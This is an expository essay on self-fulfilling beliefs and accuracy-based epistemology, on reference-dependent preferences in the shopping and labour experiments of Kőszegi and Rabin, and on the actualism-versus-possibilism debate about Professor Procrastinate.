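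In *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, Marxen answers with the example of a car trader choosing between a new car and a used one with the same market value. The new car will lose value as soon as he acquires it. How a car came to have its market value doesn't matter to him, but he should consider how acquiring it will change that value. Which analogy is better depends on whether we want accuracy however we can get it, as the trader wants money, or only if we get it in a particular way. Konek and Levinstein need it to be the latter, but then accuracy alone doesn't explain why Emily should believe what she sees.

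### Carr's dilemma

Carr's main example has the same structure as Leap. Your reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will do it. Suppose your credence in success, conditional on this claim, was 0.5 before you heard it. Conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence, says that your credence should now be 0.5. But to be as accurate as possible, you should be certain of success or certain of failure. Evidential and causal calculations both give this result, because your confidence both indicates and causes your success.

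Carr argues that your evidence at least permits a credence of 0.5. You might know from experience that you tend to stay uncertain in situations like this. Your teacher's information also favours neither success nor failure, so 0.5 seems a natural response. And it would be strange if the same evidence supported complete confidence and complete disbelief but nothing in between.

Yet epistemologists had proved that planning to conditionalize always maximizes expected accuracy. Carr explains that their formula scores a credence even in possibilities where you don't have it. If you are now 0.5 confident of success, the formula gives certainty of success an expected penalty of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and a credence of 0.5 a penalty of 0.25. But you know that if you were certain of success, you would succeed and your penalty would be zero, so you shouldn't expect a penalty of 0.5 from being certain.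 Carr thinks the formula makes sense only for credence functions as mathematical objects, not for anyone's state of mind.

This leaves a dilemma. If we score credences by how accurate they would be when someone has them, we can say that rational belief aims at accuracy, but we have to give up conditionalization and, in some cases, even coherence, the requirement that credences obey the laws of probability. If we keep the other formula, we keep these rules but can no longer explain why anyone should follow them. Carr keeps the rules and accepts that they need some other justification.

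The same problem arises for credences about your own credences, even without any special causes. A rule that scores credences by their accuracy when you have them always requires you to be certain of what your credences are, because you can make your beliefs about them accurate. Carr objects that psychology is empirical and that people can rationally doubt what they find by introspection. The other formula has the opposite fault, because it can permit someone to be certain of a claim while also being certain that she doesn't believe it.

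Separating states from acts helps less with the handstand than it did with Emily. Emily's state after taking the bribe conflicts with what she sees, but if you become certain that you will do the handstand, nothing is wrong with your resulting state, because it matches the chance. Carr makes this objection to Joyce, who drew a similar distinction, and it seems to apply to Konek and Levinstein too. They permit every credence from 0 to 1 in Leap, so their test can't explain why conditionalization should keep your credence at 0.5.

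Matching the chance also doesn't show that a credence is supported by evidence. In another of Carr's examples, adopting a credence of 0.79 makes the chance of success exactly 0.79, while adopting any other credence makes the chance 0.5 higher or lower than that credence. The only fixed point is 0.79, but it would be odd to say that your evidence supports success to degree 0.79. Alice's 0.5 may look more reasonable partly because it is halfway between certainty that she will get the promotion and certainty that she won't.

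### The toothbrush

A self-fulfilling belief can also go against clear evidence. Marxen, in *On the Epistemic Rationality and Significance of Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, gives the example of believing that you will never use your toothbrush again. You have strong evidence that you will, since you aren't due to buy a new one for a month. But if you became convinced that you wouldn't, you would throw the brush away, and your belief would be true. Believing this now seems plainly irrational, which is puzzling if belief aims at truth, because the belief is sure to be true if you hold it.

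Joyce agrees with William James that wishful thinking can be legitimate if the belief helps make itself true. Marxen argues against this on the premise that if it is rational to believe something, it is also rational to act as if it is probably true.

Marxen's main example is Friedrich, who rarely has a terrible day at work. When he does, it is almost always because he was convinced beforehand that the day would be terrible, which made him depressed. After a terrible day he has to see his therapist during the next day's lunch break. Tomorrow that would mean cancelling lunch with his inflexible in-laws and appeasing them with an expensive gift certificate. The probability that today will be terrible is 0.05 overall, 0.99 if he becomes convinced that it will be, and 0.04 if he rejects the idea. The expected penalty is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for a credence of 0.99 in a terrible day and 0.04 ×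 0.96 = 0.0384 for a credence of 0.04, so the gloomy belief has the better expected accuracy. But it would be absurd for Friedrich to cancel lunch when the chance of a terrible day is 5%, so Marxen concludes that the belief isn't rational either.

The 5% depends on Friedrich's prediction about whether he will become convinced. If q is his credence that he will, and he will otherwise reject the idea, the probability of a terrible day is 0.04 + 0.95q, which equals 0.05 when q is about 1%. If he did become convinced, he would be right to cancel lunch. A defender of the belief could therefore say that it is still rational to act on it, but only once he has it. Marxen requires the action to be rational before he has the belief. That requirement is reasonable if a belief is rational only when a person has good grounds for it before forming it, but defenders of self-fulfilling beliefs deny that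 such prior grounds are necessary.

In *Closing the Case on Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, Marxen also argues on logical grounds that two principles conflict. The first is that if it is rational to believe something, it is rational to believe that either it or something else is true. The second is that it is rational to believe whatever is likely to be true if you believe it. If you may believe that you will never use the toothbrush again, then by the first principle you may also believe that either you will never use it again or you will win the lottery. But someone who believed only the longer claim might well keep the brush, and then the claim would almost certainly be false. *Self-Fulfilling Beliefs: A Defence* disputes the argument, and *Self-Fulfilling Beliefs* holds that the rationality of such beliefs is compatible with the first principle. One way to reconcile them would be to say that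 you may accept the longer claim only after accepting the shorter one, by which time you will have thrown the brush away.

Richard Pettigrew, who has developed the theory of accuracy in most detail, accepts its verdicts and tries to explain why they look wrong. He thinks people judge a credence by quickly checking whether it fits the evidence, which is reliable except in bizarre cases such as Imps, where a credence affects its own accuracy. Marxen finds this a promising response to Imps but thinks it fails for self-fulfilling credences, which can arise in ordinary situations. In his example, Sony has to do some unpleasant preparation for a mathematics course. He won't do it if he becomes pessimistic, and his record gives him an even chance of avoiding pessimism. A credence of 0.5 that he will do badly seems right and has a penalty of 0.25. If he were certain that he would do badly, he almost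 certainly would, and his penalty would be close to zero.

### Picking the belief you would like to be true

Bob can be perfectly accurate by being certain that he will succeed or that he will fail, and he would much rather cross the chasm than fall into it. Since accuracy doesn't decide between the two beliefs, a natural suggestion is that he may choose the one with the better result. The philosopher David Velleman defended this "epistemic freedom" to believe for practical reasons when whatever you believe will be true. A person could even make every decision by adopting whichever self-fulfilling prediction would have the best results.

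Antill (2018), in *Epistemic freedom revisited*, objects that this confuses acquiring a true belief with believing what is true. The two aims usually go together, since you can't normally show that a belief would be true without showing that the proposition is true. But in his example, a millionaire will make you rich if you believe that you will be rich. You can show that believing it would give you a true belief, and that disbelieving it would too, without showing whether you will be rich. Antill argues that if belief aims at working out whether something is true, it is neither possible nor permissible to settle the question by what you would like.

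The transparency that Liu and Price discussed makes the difficulty worse. To find out whether you will be rich, you need to know whether you believe you will be. But you normally find out whether you believe it by considering whether you will be rich, so the reasoning is circular.

Cormik and Edelszten (2023) discuss a reply by Rik Peels, who thinks that knowing a belief will fulfil itself justifies choosing it in advance. As they present it, Antill answers that to be justified both in acquiring a belief and in acquiring its opposite, you would need evidence that both were true, which is impossible. This answer assumes that evidence for a belief must be evidence that the proposition is true whether or not you believe it, and Peels can reject that assumption.

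Antill's distinction explains the toothbrush well, because there your evidence already tells you what is true. It is less helpful to Bob, who has no such evidence but must still have some degree of confidence when he jumps. He may have excellent practical reasons to do something that would raise his confidence, such as practising on a narrower gap. Konek and Levinstein would allow this too, since they think it can be useful to get yourself to believe something your evidence doesn't support. But Antill denies that the usefulness of a belief could itself be Bob's reason for believing it.

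### Credences with no stable value

Unlike Bob, who has too many fixed points, some people have none. Konek and Levinstein change Promotion so that Alice's boss is certain to promote her if her credence that she will be promoted is below one half, and certain not to otherwise. If her credence is 0.4, she should be certain she will get the promotion, and if it is 0.6, she should be certain she won't. In the original case, the chance fell gradually from 1 to 0 as her credence rose from 0 to 1, so the two had to be equal at some point. Here the chance jumps from 1 to 0 at one half and never equals her credence.

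The philosopher Michael Caie has studied sentences that work in the same way, such as one that is true if and only if your credence in it is below one half. He argues that in these cases it can be rational to have incoherent credences. Carr illustrates his argument with another handstand. Let H be the proposition that you will do it, and suppose H is true if and only if your credence in H is at most 0.5. The total penalty for your credences in H and in not-H is then:

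| Credence in H | Credence in not-H | Penalty if H is true | Penalty if H is false | Penalty if you have these credences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 |

The credences in the second row are incoherent, because they add up to 0.5 instead of 1. But they make H true, so the credence of 0 in not-H is exactly right, and the total penalty is only 0.25. No coherent pair has a penalty below 0.5. Caie concludes that someone who aims at accuracy should sometimes be incoherent.

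Joyce argued in 1998 that incoherent credences are always defective, because some coherent credences are closer to the truth however things turn out. The credences in the third row are an example, since their penalty is lower than the second row's whether H is true or false. But if you adopted those credences, H would be false and your penalty would be 1.125. So Joyce compares the rows using the third and fourth columns, while Caie uses the last.

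Joyce replied to Caie by separating the choice of a credence from the state it produces. If a predictor will reward you for taking a pill that makes you open only one door in Newcomb's Problem, a causal decision theorist can advise you to take it and still call the later choice irrational. Similarly, it might be good to adopt incoherent credences even though it would be irrational to have them. Konek and Levinstein think no credence is rational in their altered version of Promotion. They compare Alice with Betsy, who has two buttons that can detect her preferences and pay money into her bank account. Whichever button she prefers pays $50 and the other pays $100. If she has no preference, one pays $10 and the other pays nothing. Whatever attitude she has, she ought to have a different one. Konek and Levinstein think this is the fault of the world rather than of their account of rationality.

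Carr draws less from these cases than from the first handstand, since the alternative to being incoherent is a coherent credence that you would want to abandon as soon as you noticed it. But incoherence has the same problem. If you know that your credence in H is 0.5, you can work out that H is true, and you are already certain that not-H is false. You can keep your penalty at 0.25 only by not concluding that H is true, because H would be false if you became certain of it.

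## The shopper whose expectations change what a purchase is worth

A person's expectations can also change how well off she is. Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2011) begin *Reference Points and Effort Provision* with two workers who each get a 5% raise. One had expected 10% and the other had expected no raise. The first worker is presumably less satisfied.

*A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006), by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, turned this into a theory of choice. It divides a person's utility into two parts. Consumption utility is what she gets from the things themselves. Gain-loss utility comes from comparing what she gets with her reference point, which is what she recently expected to get. She makes the comparison separately for each kind of good, so buying shoes unexpectedly is a gain in shoes and a loss in money. Losses weigh more than gains of the same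 size, an idea from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory. If she wasn't sure what to expect, she compares what she gets with each outcome she had thought possible, weighted by how likely she thought it was.

Economists had usually taken the reference point to be the status quo, what a person already has. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that this can't explain why someone who misses a concert she expected to attend feels worse than someone who never expected to go, since neither owned the concert. They also think expectations explain the endowment effect, people's tendency to value an object more once they own it. People in experiments normally expect to keep what they have just been given, whereas shopkeepers expect to sell their stock and so don't feel a sale as a loss.

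### Shoes that cost more than they are worth

Suppose a pair of shoes is worth 100 to a shopper and costs 120. She gives gain-loss utility the same weight as consumption utility, and losses count twice as much as gains. Before she reaches the shop, she has credence q that she will buy the shoes at that price.

If she buys them, her consumption utility is 100 − 120 = −20. Compared with going home without them, she has gained shoes worth 100 and lost 120 in money, which feels like a loss of 240. That comparison comes to −140 and has weight 1 − q. Compared with buying them, there is no gain or loss. So

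buying = −20 − 140(1 − q) = −160 + 140q.

If she doesn't buy them, her consumption utility is 0. Compared with buying, she has kept 120 and lost the shoes, which feels like a loss of 200. That comparison comes to −80 and has weight q, so

not buying = −80q.

| Credence that she will buy (q) | Buying | Not buying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −160 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −90 | −40 |
| 0.73 | −58 | −58 |
| 1 | −20 | −80 |

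Buying is better once q is above 8/11, or about 0.73. The shopper does best to buy the shoes if she is sure she will, and to leave them if she is sure she won't. The choice is therefore self-reinforcing, as looking for cake in Damascus was under causal decision theory.

Kőszegi and Rabin call a plan a personal equilibrium if carrying it out is best for someone who expected to carry it out. Buying and not buying are both personal equilibria here, with payoffs of −20 and 0. Not buying is the preferred personal equilibrium, meaning the one with the highest expected utility. With these weights, both plans are personal equilibria at any price between about 67 and 150, but buying is preferred only up to 100. More generally, Kőszegi and Rabin prove that when nothing is uncertain, a person who always follows her preferred plan chooses as she would if she had no feelings of gain or loss.

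The shopper does worst when she is undecided. If she is equally likely to buy or not and knows it, her expected payoff is the average of −90 and −40, or −65, which is lower than the payoff of either settled plan. Whatever she does, she loses something she half expected to have. The traveller fleeing Death also averaged her scores while undecided, but the shopper's average is a correct forecast and the traveller's was not, because the shopper's payoff depends partly on what she expects.

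### How a seller can profit

A shopper who never thought of buying the shoes will keep her money. But suppose a salesman gets her to try them on and picture herself wearing them, until she is 80% confident she will buy them. Buying is now worth −48 and leaving is worth −64, so she pays 120 for shoes worth 100 to her. If the shoes cost the shop 70, it makes a profit of 50. She is 48 worse off than if she had never thought about them.

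Kőszegi and Rabin mention car dealers who promise a very low price and try to raise it once the customer has got used to the idea of buying. The same trick works with the shoes. The shopper would buy them at 60 whatever she had expected, so if the shop promises that price, she becomes certain she will buy. At the till, the price is 115. If she pays it, her consumption utility is −15 and the extra 55 feels like a loss of 110, for a total of −125. If she walks out, she gains the 60 she expected to spend but feels the loss of the shoes as 200, for a total of −140. So she pays, though she would have refused a price of 115 if she had come in expecting to buy nothing.

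With these weights, the most she will pay is 100 plus a third of the promised price, so the shop shouldn't promise too low a price. If it promises 60, it can charge up to 120, but if it promises 30, it can charge only up to 110, because the real price then looks worse by comparison. Kőszegi and Rabin call this the comparison effect. The attachment effect works in the opposite direction, because expecting to have the shoes makes her willing to pay more.

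A seller can raise customers' expectations of buying without lying to them. Rutledge, Alladi and Cheung (2022), in *Price Expectations and Reference-Dependent Preferences*, describe a later result by Paul Heidhues and Kőszegi, in which a monopolist whose customers have these preferences does best by combining unpredictable discounts with a high regular price. The discounts make customers expect to own the product, and they then pay the regular price when there is no discount.

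Even when a shop is honest about its prices, a shopper can end up worse off than if it were closed. Kőszegi and Rabin consider shoes worth 100 that are equally likely to be free or to cost 50. The only personal equilibrium is to buy them at either price. She knows she will take them if they are free, and that expectation makes her attached enough to pay 50 if they aren't. On average she gains 75 in consumption utility. But there is a one-in-four chance that she pays 50 and compares it with paying nothing, and the same chance that she pays nothing and compares it with paying 50. If losses count eight times as much as gains, these comparisons add 0.25 × 50 − 0.25 × 400 = −87.5, which brings her total to −12.5. She would do better to plan never to buy, but she couldn't keep to that plan once she saw free shoes. Eight is an extreme figure, and if losses count twice as much as gains, her total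 is 62.5.

### How a bad plan locks itself in

If the shopper expected to buy the shoes, going home without them really is worse for her, just as taking the umbrella really was worse for the walker who had looked forward to having her hands free. Goodhart's law therefore doesn't fit her choice at the till, since a score that ignored her expectations would leave out some of her disappointment. If she was certain she would buy the shoes, it is reasonable for her to buy them at 120, because buying them scores −20 and going without them scores −80.

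If she made a mistake, it was expecting to buy. She could have planned not to buy, kept to that plan, and had a payoff of 0. When she is still deciding what to expect, she should compare the payoff of each plan for someone who expects to follow it, which is −20 for buying and 0 for not buying. At the till, her expectation is already set, so she should compare the payoffs in the row of the table that matches it. She can therefore make the best choice available at the till and still end up with the worse plan.

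Changing her mind at the till doesn't spare the shopper a feeling of loss, because the model's reference point is what she expected in the recent past, not what she believes now. Kőszegi and Rabin give the example of someone who learns that she won't receive $100 she has long expected. She believes the news at once, but five minutes later she still feels the missing money as a loss. Similarly, a shopper who decides at the till not to buy the shoes will still miss them on the way home. If she can wait until she no longer expects to have them, she can leave them without feeling a loss. Waiting overnight therefore helps her, but it costs the shop a sale. The theory doesn't say how long the delay must be, and Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that deciding what counts as a recent expectation takes judgment.

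Preferred personal equilibrium assumes that people choose their expectations well. This is plausible for someone who plans a shopping trip with a budget, but much less so for someone whose expectations come from advertising or from a friend who assumes she will buy. The second shopper may have a consistent plan and correctly predict what she will do, yet still be 20 worse off than she needed to be.

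### Expecting less to avoid disappointment

Kőszegi and Rabin prove that, for a given outcome, a person is happier if her reference point was lower. This seems to recommend always expecting the worst. Suppose an employee has an even chance of a bonus worth 100 to her, and let r be her credence that she will get it. With the same weights as before, getting it is worth 100 + 100(1 − r) and not getting it is worth −200r, so on average she can expect

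0.5 × (200 − 100r) + 0.5 × (−200r) = 100 − 150r.

If she has the correct credence of 0.5, this is 25. If she convinces herself that she won't get the bonus, it is 100, although her chance of getting it hasn't changed.

Kőszegi and Rabin rule this out by assuming that people's expectations are correct, but that assumption doesn't show that the employee would be foolish to be gloomy if she could. Whether she is gaming the measure depends on what it is for. If it is meant to record how she will feel, she isn't gaming it, because she will feel better. If it is meant to show how good her job is, she has raised the score without improving the job, and Goodhart's law applies. The employee has also given up an accurate belief, as Emily did when she denied that there was a child on the grass, and she may need that belief for other decisions, such as whether she can afford a holiday.

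The shopper can lower her expectations without deceiving herself. If she decides not to buy the shoes, she correctly expects to go home without them, and her payoff rises from −20 to 0. But if she tells herself she won't buy them and then does, her payoff is −160, the worst in the table. Expecting not to buy lowers her reference point for shoes but raises it for money, so spending the 120 hurts more.

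### Counting zeros for an uncertain wage

These conclusions depend on whether expectations set people's reference points. Abeler and colleagues tested this by paying students in Bonn to count the zeros in tables of 150 ones and zeros. After a practice stage, each student could work for up to an hour at 20 cents a table and stop at any time. Before starting, the student chose one of two sealed envelopes. One contained a card saying "Acquired earnings" and the other a card with a fixed payment, which was €3 for 60 students and €7 for another 60. Students opened their envelopes only after they had finished working.

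According to the standard theory, the size of the fixed payment shouldn't affect how long anyone works. Each extra table adds 20 cents with probability one-half, or 10 cents on average, whatever the fixed payment is. But someone who dislikes falling short of what she expected has a reason to keep her earnings close to the fixed payment, so that she won't be very disappointed whichever envelope she gets. With the shopper's weights, an extra table is worth 15 cents to her while her earnings are below the fixed payment and only 5 cents once they are above it.

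Students with the €3 card stopped at €7.37 on average, and those with the €7 card stopped at €9.22. In the €3 group, 15% stopped at exactly €3, compared with 1.7% in the €7 group. In the €7 group, 16.7% stopped at exactly €7, compared with 3.3% in the €3 group. To check whether students were simply drawn to a number they had seen, Abeler and colleagues changed the cards to "5 euros plus acquired earnings" and "8 euros". Neither card mentioned €3, but stopping there still made the two payments equal, and 13.3% of students did so.

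Heffetz (2018), in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?*, reviews the follow-up work. Keith Ericson and Andreas Fuster pointed out that the students didn't know the fixed payment had been set at random, so they may have taken it as a hint about how much work was appropriate. Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 318 people and found a statistically insignificant effect about a third as large. Uri Gneezy and colleagues then ran versions that dealt with the problem of hints. Everyone knew that the alternative to their earnings might be $0 or $14, and only the chances differed between groups. People with a two-eighths chance of getting $14 worked much less than those with a one-eighth chance, but people with a three-eighths chance worked slightly more than the one-eighth group. Heffetz knows of no model that explains this.

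He also shows that almost any result is consistent with personal equilibrium alone, because many different amounts of work can be personal equilibria for the same person. Predicting that people will work more when they expect more requires assuming either that they pick the best equilibrium or that their expectations adjust to whatever they choose before they learn the outcome.

### Mugs, pens and dice

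Other experiments have tested whether people become attached to an object because they expect to keep it. Ericson and Fuster gave 45 people a mug and tossed a coin in front of them to decide whether they had a 10% or a 90% chance of being allowed to swap it for a pen. Of those who would probably have to keep the mug, 77% wanted to keep it, compared with 43% of those who could probably swap. In an earlier version with 63 people, who weren't told that their chances had been set at random, the pattern was reversed, with figures of 38% and 71%.

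Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, treated a mug and a pen alike except for how likely people were to end up with each. They found no sign that expectations alone produced any of the endowment effect. Their later experiments, with 560 people, also ruled out a difference as large as Ericson and Fuster's 34 percentage points. Smith (2018) used a lottery to change people's expectations and found that this change didn't affect how much they valued a good. The evidence from gambling was more favourable. Sprenger (2010), in *An Endowment Effect for Risk*, found that people were more willing to take risks when their reference point was a gamble.

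Heffetz suspected that people in the failed experiments had understood the probabilities but hadn't yet absorbed them. He therefore had participants roll a die 18 times and colour in a square after each roll. Some recorded whether they rolled a four, the event that would later decide whether their choice counted. Others recorded whether the number was odd or even, which would not affect whether their choice counted. Including the comparable earlier experiments, he had results for 822 people. The table shows how many percentage points more likely people were to choose an item if a coin toss had assigned it to them.

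| | Their choice would probably count | They would probably have to keep the item |
|---|---|---|
| No dice, or irrelevant dice | 21 | 7 |
| Relevant dice | 2 | 20 |

If expecting to keep an object creates attachment, the number on the right should be larger, but it was larger only after the relevant dice rolls. Similar exercises made no clear difference in two experiments on counting zeros, with 127 and 120 people. The dice result supports the theory, but it also suggests that a correct belief about the odds isn't enough to set a reference point. For the shopper, this would mean that a salesman who gets her to try on the shoes makes her more attached to them than one who only convinces her that she will probably buy them.

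Rutledge and colleagues tested the comparison effect with 90 students in Sydney. Each student received a mug and had a 90% chance of having to sell it at a fixed price, 10 cents for some and $6 for others. Otherwise, they could name the lowest price they would accept. Students who expect $6 should feel worse about not selling and so accept less. They asked for $0.79 to $2.06 less, depending on the analysis, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Rutledge and colleagues calculate that a reliable test would have needed more than 1,400 people.

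### People who care more about gains

The most recent large study, *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026), offers a reason for the mixed results. It points out that earlier tests assumed everyone minds losses more than they enjoy gains. People who care more about gains should respond to expectations in the opposite way, so averaging everyone together could hide both effects.

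The researchers first measured how 500 students in San Diego weighed gains and losses by asking how many lines of blurry Greek text they would copy for a fixed wage and for an uncertain wage with the same average. People who give losses more weight should offer less work when the wage is uncertain. Of the 453 students with usable answers, 70.6% gave more weight to losses and 29.4% gave more weight to gains. The students then chose how much to work when there was a 50% chance they would be paid for their work and a 50% chance they would instead get either $20 or nothing. They offered about 26% more work when $20 was the more likely of those two amounts, and the effect was larger for those who gave losses more weight. But the students who gave gains more weight also offered slightly more work on average, when under the theory they should have offered less.

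The second experiment involved 1,024 people in Bonn, who could keep an object or exchange it for another. Some of them also had a 50% chance of having to exchange it whatever they chose. This should make loss-averse people more willing to exchange, because trying to keep the object leaves them unsure which one they will end up with. On average, it made no difference. But the response varied with people's attitudes to losses, which Campos-Mercade and colleagues had already estimated using a different pair of objects. Among people who weighed losses twice as heavily as gains, the chance of a forced exchange raised the share choosing to exchange by about 10 percentage points. Among those who weighed gains and losses equally, it lowered the share by about 12 points, though the theory predicts no change for them.

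This is the best evidence so far that expectations help to set reference points, and it explains how real effects can average to zero. It also suggests that the theory is incomplete. Campos-Mercade and colleagues accept this, and suggest that the status quo, attention and anchoring may matter too. In the San Diego experiment, a separate measure of loss aversion based on gambles did not predict how people responded to expectations. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) proposes a rival account in which the reference point comes from a person's preferences rather than from a plan that she correctly expects to follow. On that account, the shopper's expectation of buying wouldn't by itself give her a reason to buy.

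Suppose Kőszegi and Rabin are right about expectations, but a shopper counts losses only half as much as gains. Buying the shoes at 120 is then worth 20 − 40q to her, and not buying is worth 70q. If she is sure she won't buy, she does better to buy, by 20 to 0, because she enjoys the unexpected shoes more than she minds the unexpected expense. If she is sure she will buy, she does better to leave, by 70 to −20, because she enjoys keeping money she expected to spend. Neither plan is a personal equilibrium, and a salesman who makes her more confident that she will buy also makes her more likely to leave without buying.

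## The reviewer who expects to procrastinate

A person's expectations about her own behavior can also affect which commitments she should take on. The philosopher Holly Smith, then writing as Holly Goldman, introduced the standard example in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made it famous in 1986. In the example, an editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. She is the best person for the job, and nothing would prevent her from writing the review on time. But she knows her habits and suspects that if she accepts, she will never write it.

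Suppose that accepting the invitation and writing the review is worth 10. Declining is worth 5, because the editor will find someone less suitable, and accepting without writing is worth 0. If q is her credence that she will write the review once she has accepted, accepting is worth

q × 10 + (1 − q) × 0 = 10q,

so she does better to decline whenever q is below one half.

Spohn and Levi's objection to self-prediction concerns the choice a person is making now. It doesn't apply here, because the professor will decide later whether to write the review. The value 10q depends on how confident she is that she will write it after accepting, so it needn't change as she becomes more confident that she will accept.

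Even so, it seems wrong that she no longer has to take on the review if q drops from 0.6 to 0.4 and the value of accepting drops from 6 to 4. The book is as good as before, and she is just as able to write about it. As a forecast of how accepting would turn out, 10q should fall when she gets evidence that she is unreliable. But if 10q also settles what she ought to do, she can lower the standard she has to meet by expecting less of herself, which fits Goodhart's law quite well. If she is too pessimistic, she may also never find out, because declining keeps her from getting the evidence that would correct her. If the real chance that she would write the review is 0.8, she loses 8 − 5 = 3 by declining.

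### What she would do and what she could do

Most of the debate leaves q out. It treats it as a fact that the professor would freely fail to write if she accepted, even though she could write. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes the two main positions. Actualists judge an option by what the agent would do after choosing it. Accepting would lead to 0 and declining to 5, so they conclude that the professor ought to decline. Possibilists judge an option by the best the agent could do after choosing it. Accepting and then writing is worth 10, so they conclude that she ought to accept.

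Following possibilism can lead to disaster. In *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, Cohen and Timmerman give the example of Alice, who once promised to attend her former partner's wedding. The best thing she could do is go and stay sober. But if she went she would drink, and in one version she would then kill three pedestrians while driving home. Possibilism still implies that she ought to accept the invitation. Possibilists reply that she also has a conditional duty, to decline given that she would drink.

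A friend who knew all this would surely tell Alice to stay at home. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, answers that the best advice isn't always true. If a child always does the opposite of what you tell him, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, you shouldn't tell him to turn right. This is a fair point about advising other people, but Alice is asking herself what to do, and she can hardly guide herself with advice she believes to be false.

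Actualism has the opposite problem, because it lets people's bad character excuse them from duties. Suppose a murderer could avoid killing anyone today or tomorrow. If he kills one person today, he will stop there, but if he kills nobody today, he will kill ten people tomorrow. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today.

Possibilism can also be too lenient. Apathetic Andy could give his spare money to charity tomorrow whether he spends tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer, but he will give it only if he reads Singer. Possibilism permits him to play video games, since he could still give tomorrow, while actualism requires him to read Singer.

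Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they also hold that the professor ought to accept and write. On their view, this is the right answer if we compare whole courses of action, and declining is right if we compare only what she can do immediately. She can't do both, but in a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, they point out that she can still do everything she ought. If she did accept and write, it would be false that she would accept and not write, so she would have no duty to decline. They have to deny that someone who ought to accept and write ought to accept. Their view also leaves her with two answers when she has to reply to the editor.

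### Putting the odds back in

Cohen and Timmerman's *Probabilism* (2023) returns to something like the 10q calculation. It argues that if a later act is free, there is beforehand only a chance that the agent will do it, not a fact about whether she will, and that she should therefore choose the first step with the highest expected value. In its examples, Stella is a doctor who could give a patient two injections. Both together would cure him, but the first alone would harm him, and there is a 10% chance that she will give the second.

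| | Both injections | Neither | First only | Chance of the second needed to justify the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first alone kills a patient who would otherwise live | 10 | 0 | −10,000 | 99.9% |
| The patient will die tomorrow without treatment | 10 | −9,999 | −10,000 | 0.01% |

In the first case, starting treatment is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10,000) = −8,999, which is worse than 0, so Stella shouldn't start. In the second, starting is still worth −8,999, but that is better than −9,999, so she should. These verdicts are attractive. Actualism implies that she shouldn't give the first injection in either case if she was going to withhold the second, and possibilism implies that she should give it in both.

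The theory uses objective chances, so Stella can't change her duty just by becoming pessimistic about herself. The professor's q is a credence, so pessimism alone can change what the professor should do. But the complaint about excuses applies to both versions. *Probabilism* answers it for a doctor who has no chance of giving the second injection, by arguing that nobody has a duty to do what they can't. That answer doesn't cover Stella, who has a 10% chance of giving the second injection and so can give it. Her unreliability still excuses her from starting in the first case.

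### What she can settle now

On a third group of views, what an agent should do depends on what is under her control at the moment of choice. According to securitism, which Douglas Portmore defends, she should take the best course of action that she could secure by what she intends now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a professor who, if she accepted, would do so with no intention of writing, but who would follow through if she decided now both to accept and to write. On the simplest form of actualism she should decline, while on securitism she should accept and write.

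Suppose she thinks she is 30% likely to write the review if she accepts, but 90% likely if she first resolves to write it. Accepting is worth 3 in her usual frame of mind and 9 with the resolution. If she can form the resolution now, she shouldn't decline because accepting without it is worth only 3. A prediction counts only if it concerns something her present decision can't settle. If she knows that her resolutions last a week and the review will take a month, she should decline.

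This seems to be the right place for the line, but Cohen and Timmerman think securitism still excuses too much. Suppose nothing Alice decides today would keep her sober at the wedding, though she could easily refuse a drink once there. Under securitism, she has no duty to go. They also discuss a problem from Jacob Ross, in which Satanists are about to corrupt Sally's character through no fault of hers. Whatever she intends today, she will kill someone in five years, but she can make sure today that she kills one person rather than two. When the day comes, she will be able to kill nobody. Securitism implies that, as of today, she ought to kill one person then, but that on the day she ought to kill nobody.

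Concentrating on the present moment can also make procrastination worse. In Schwarz's version, Procrastinate has often decided that he would make a phone call later, but he has never followed through. He concludes that his only real options are to make the call now or to play a computer game now. The better option depends on what he expects his future self to do this afternoon, so he treats what he does later as something he can predict but not control, and he keeps putting things off.

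Cohen and Timmerman prefer hybridism, which *Moral Obligations* develops by distinguishing two moral "oughts". In the first sense, the professor ought to do the best she could, which is to accept and write the review. In the second, which takes her failings into account, she ought to decline. Holly Smith and Michael McKinsey had earlier proposed secondary duties for people who are going to neglect their primary ones. Hybridism answers much of the complaint about excuses, because q can affect what she should tell the editor without lowering the standard by which we judge her. She isn't necessarily blameless if she declines. But ethicists haven't agreed on any of these views, and a person who wants one answer to "What ought I to do?" may feel that hybridism has changed the question.

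### Treating your own choice as someone else's

White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* takes the position of the person deciding. You would like to call your mother on Mother's Day, but from past calls you expect to say something cruel. An email would be colder than a kind call but better than a cruel one. Responsible people manage their faults, which seems to be a reason to send the email. Yet you could call and be kind. If you cite your probable cruelty as a reason not to call, you seem to be treating your conduct as a fact about your surroundings.

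Berislav Marušić, whose marathon example Vavova borrowed, defends this second thought in his 2015 book *Evidence and Agency*. He argues that if it is up to you whether you do something, you should settle whether you will do it by considering the reasons for and against. He calls settling it from your record "epistemic evasion", because you are predicting when you should be deciding. So the professor may sincerely promise the review, and believe that she will write it, even if a bookmaker with the same information would bet against her.

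He also argues that relying on the record distorts the reasons themselves. It is irrational for the professor to intend to write the review while believing that she probably won't. So if her record determines what she may believe, it also determines what she may intend, and the reasons for writing count only to the extent that they make her likely to write. But how much good a review would do the author doesn't depend on the professor's habits.

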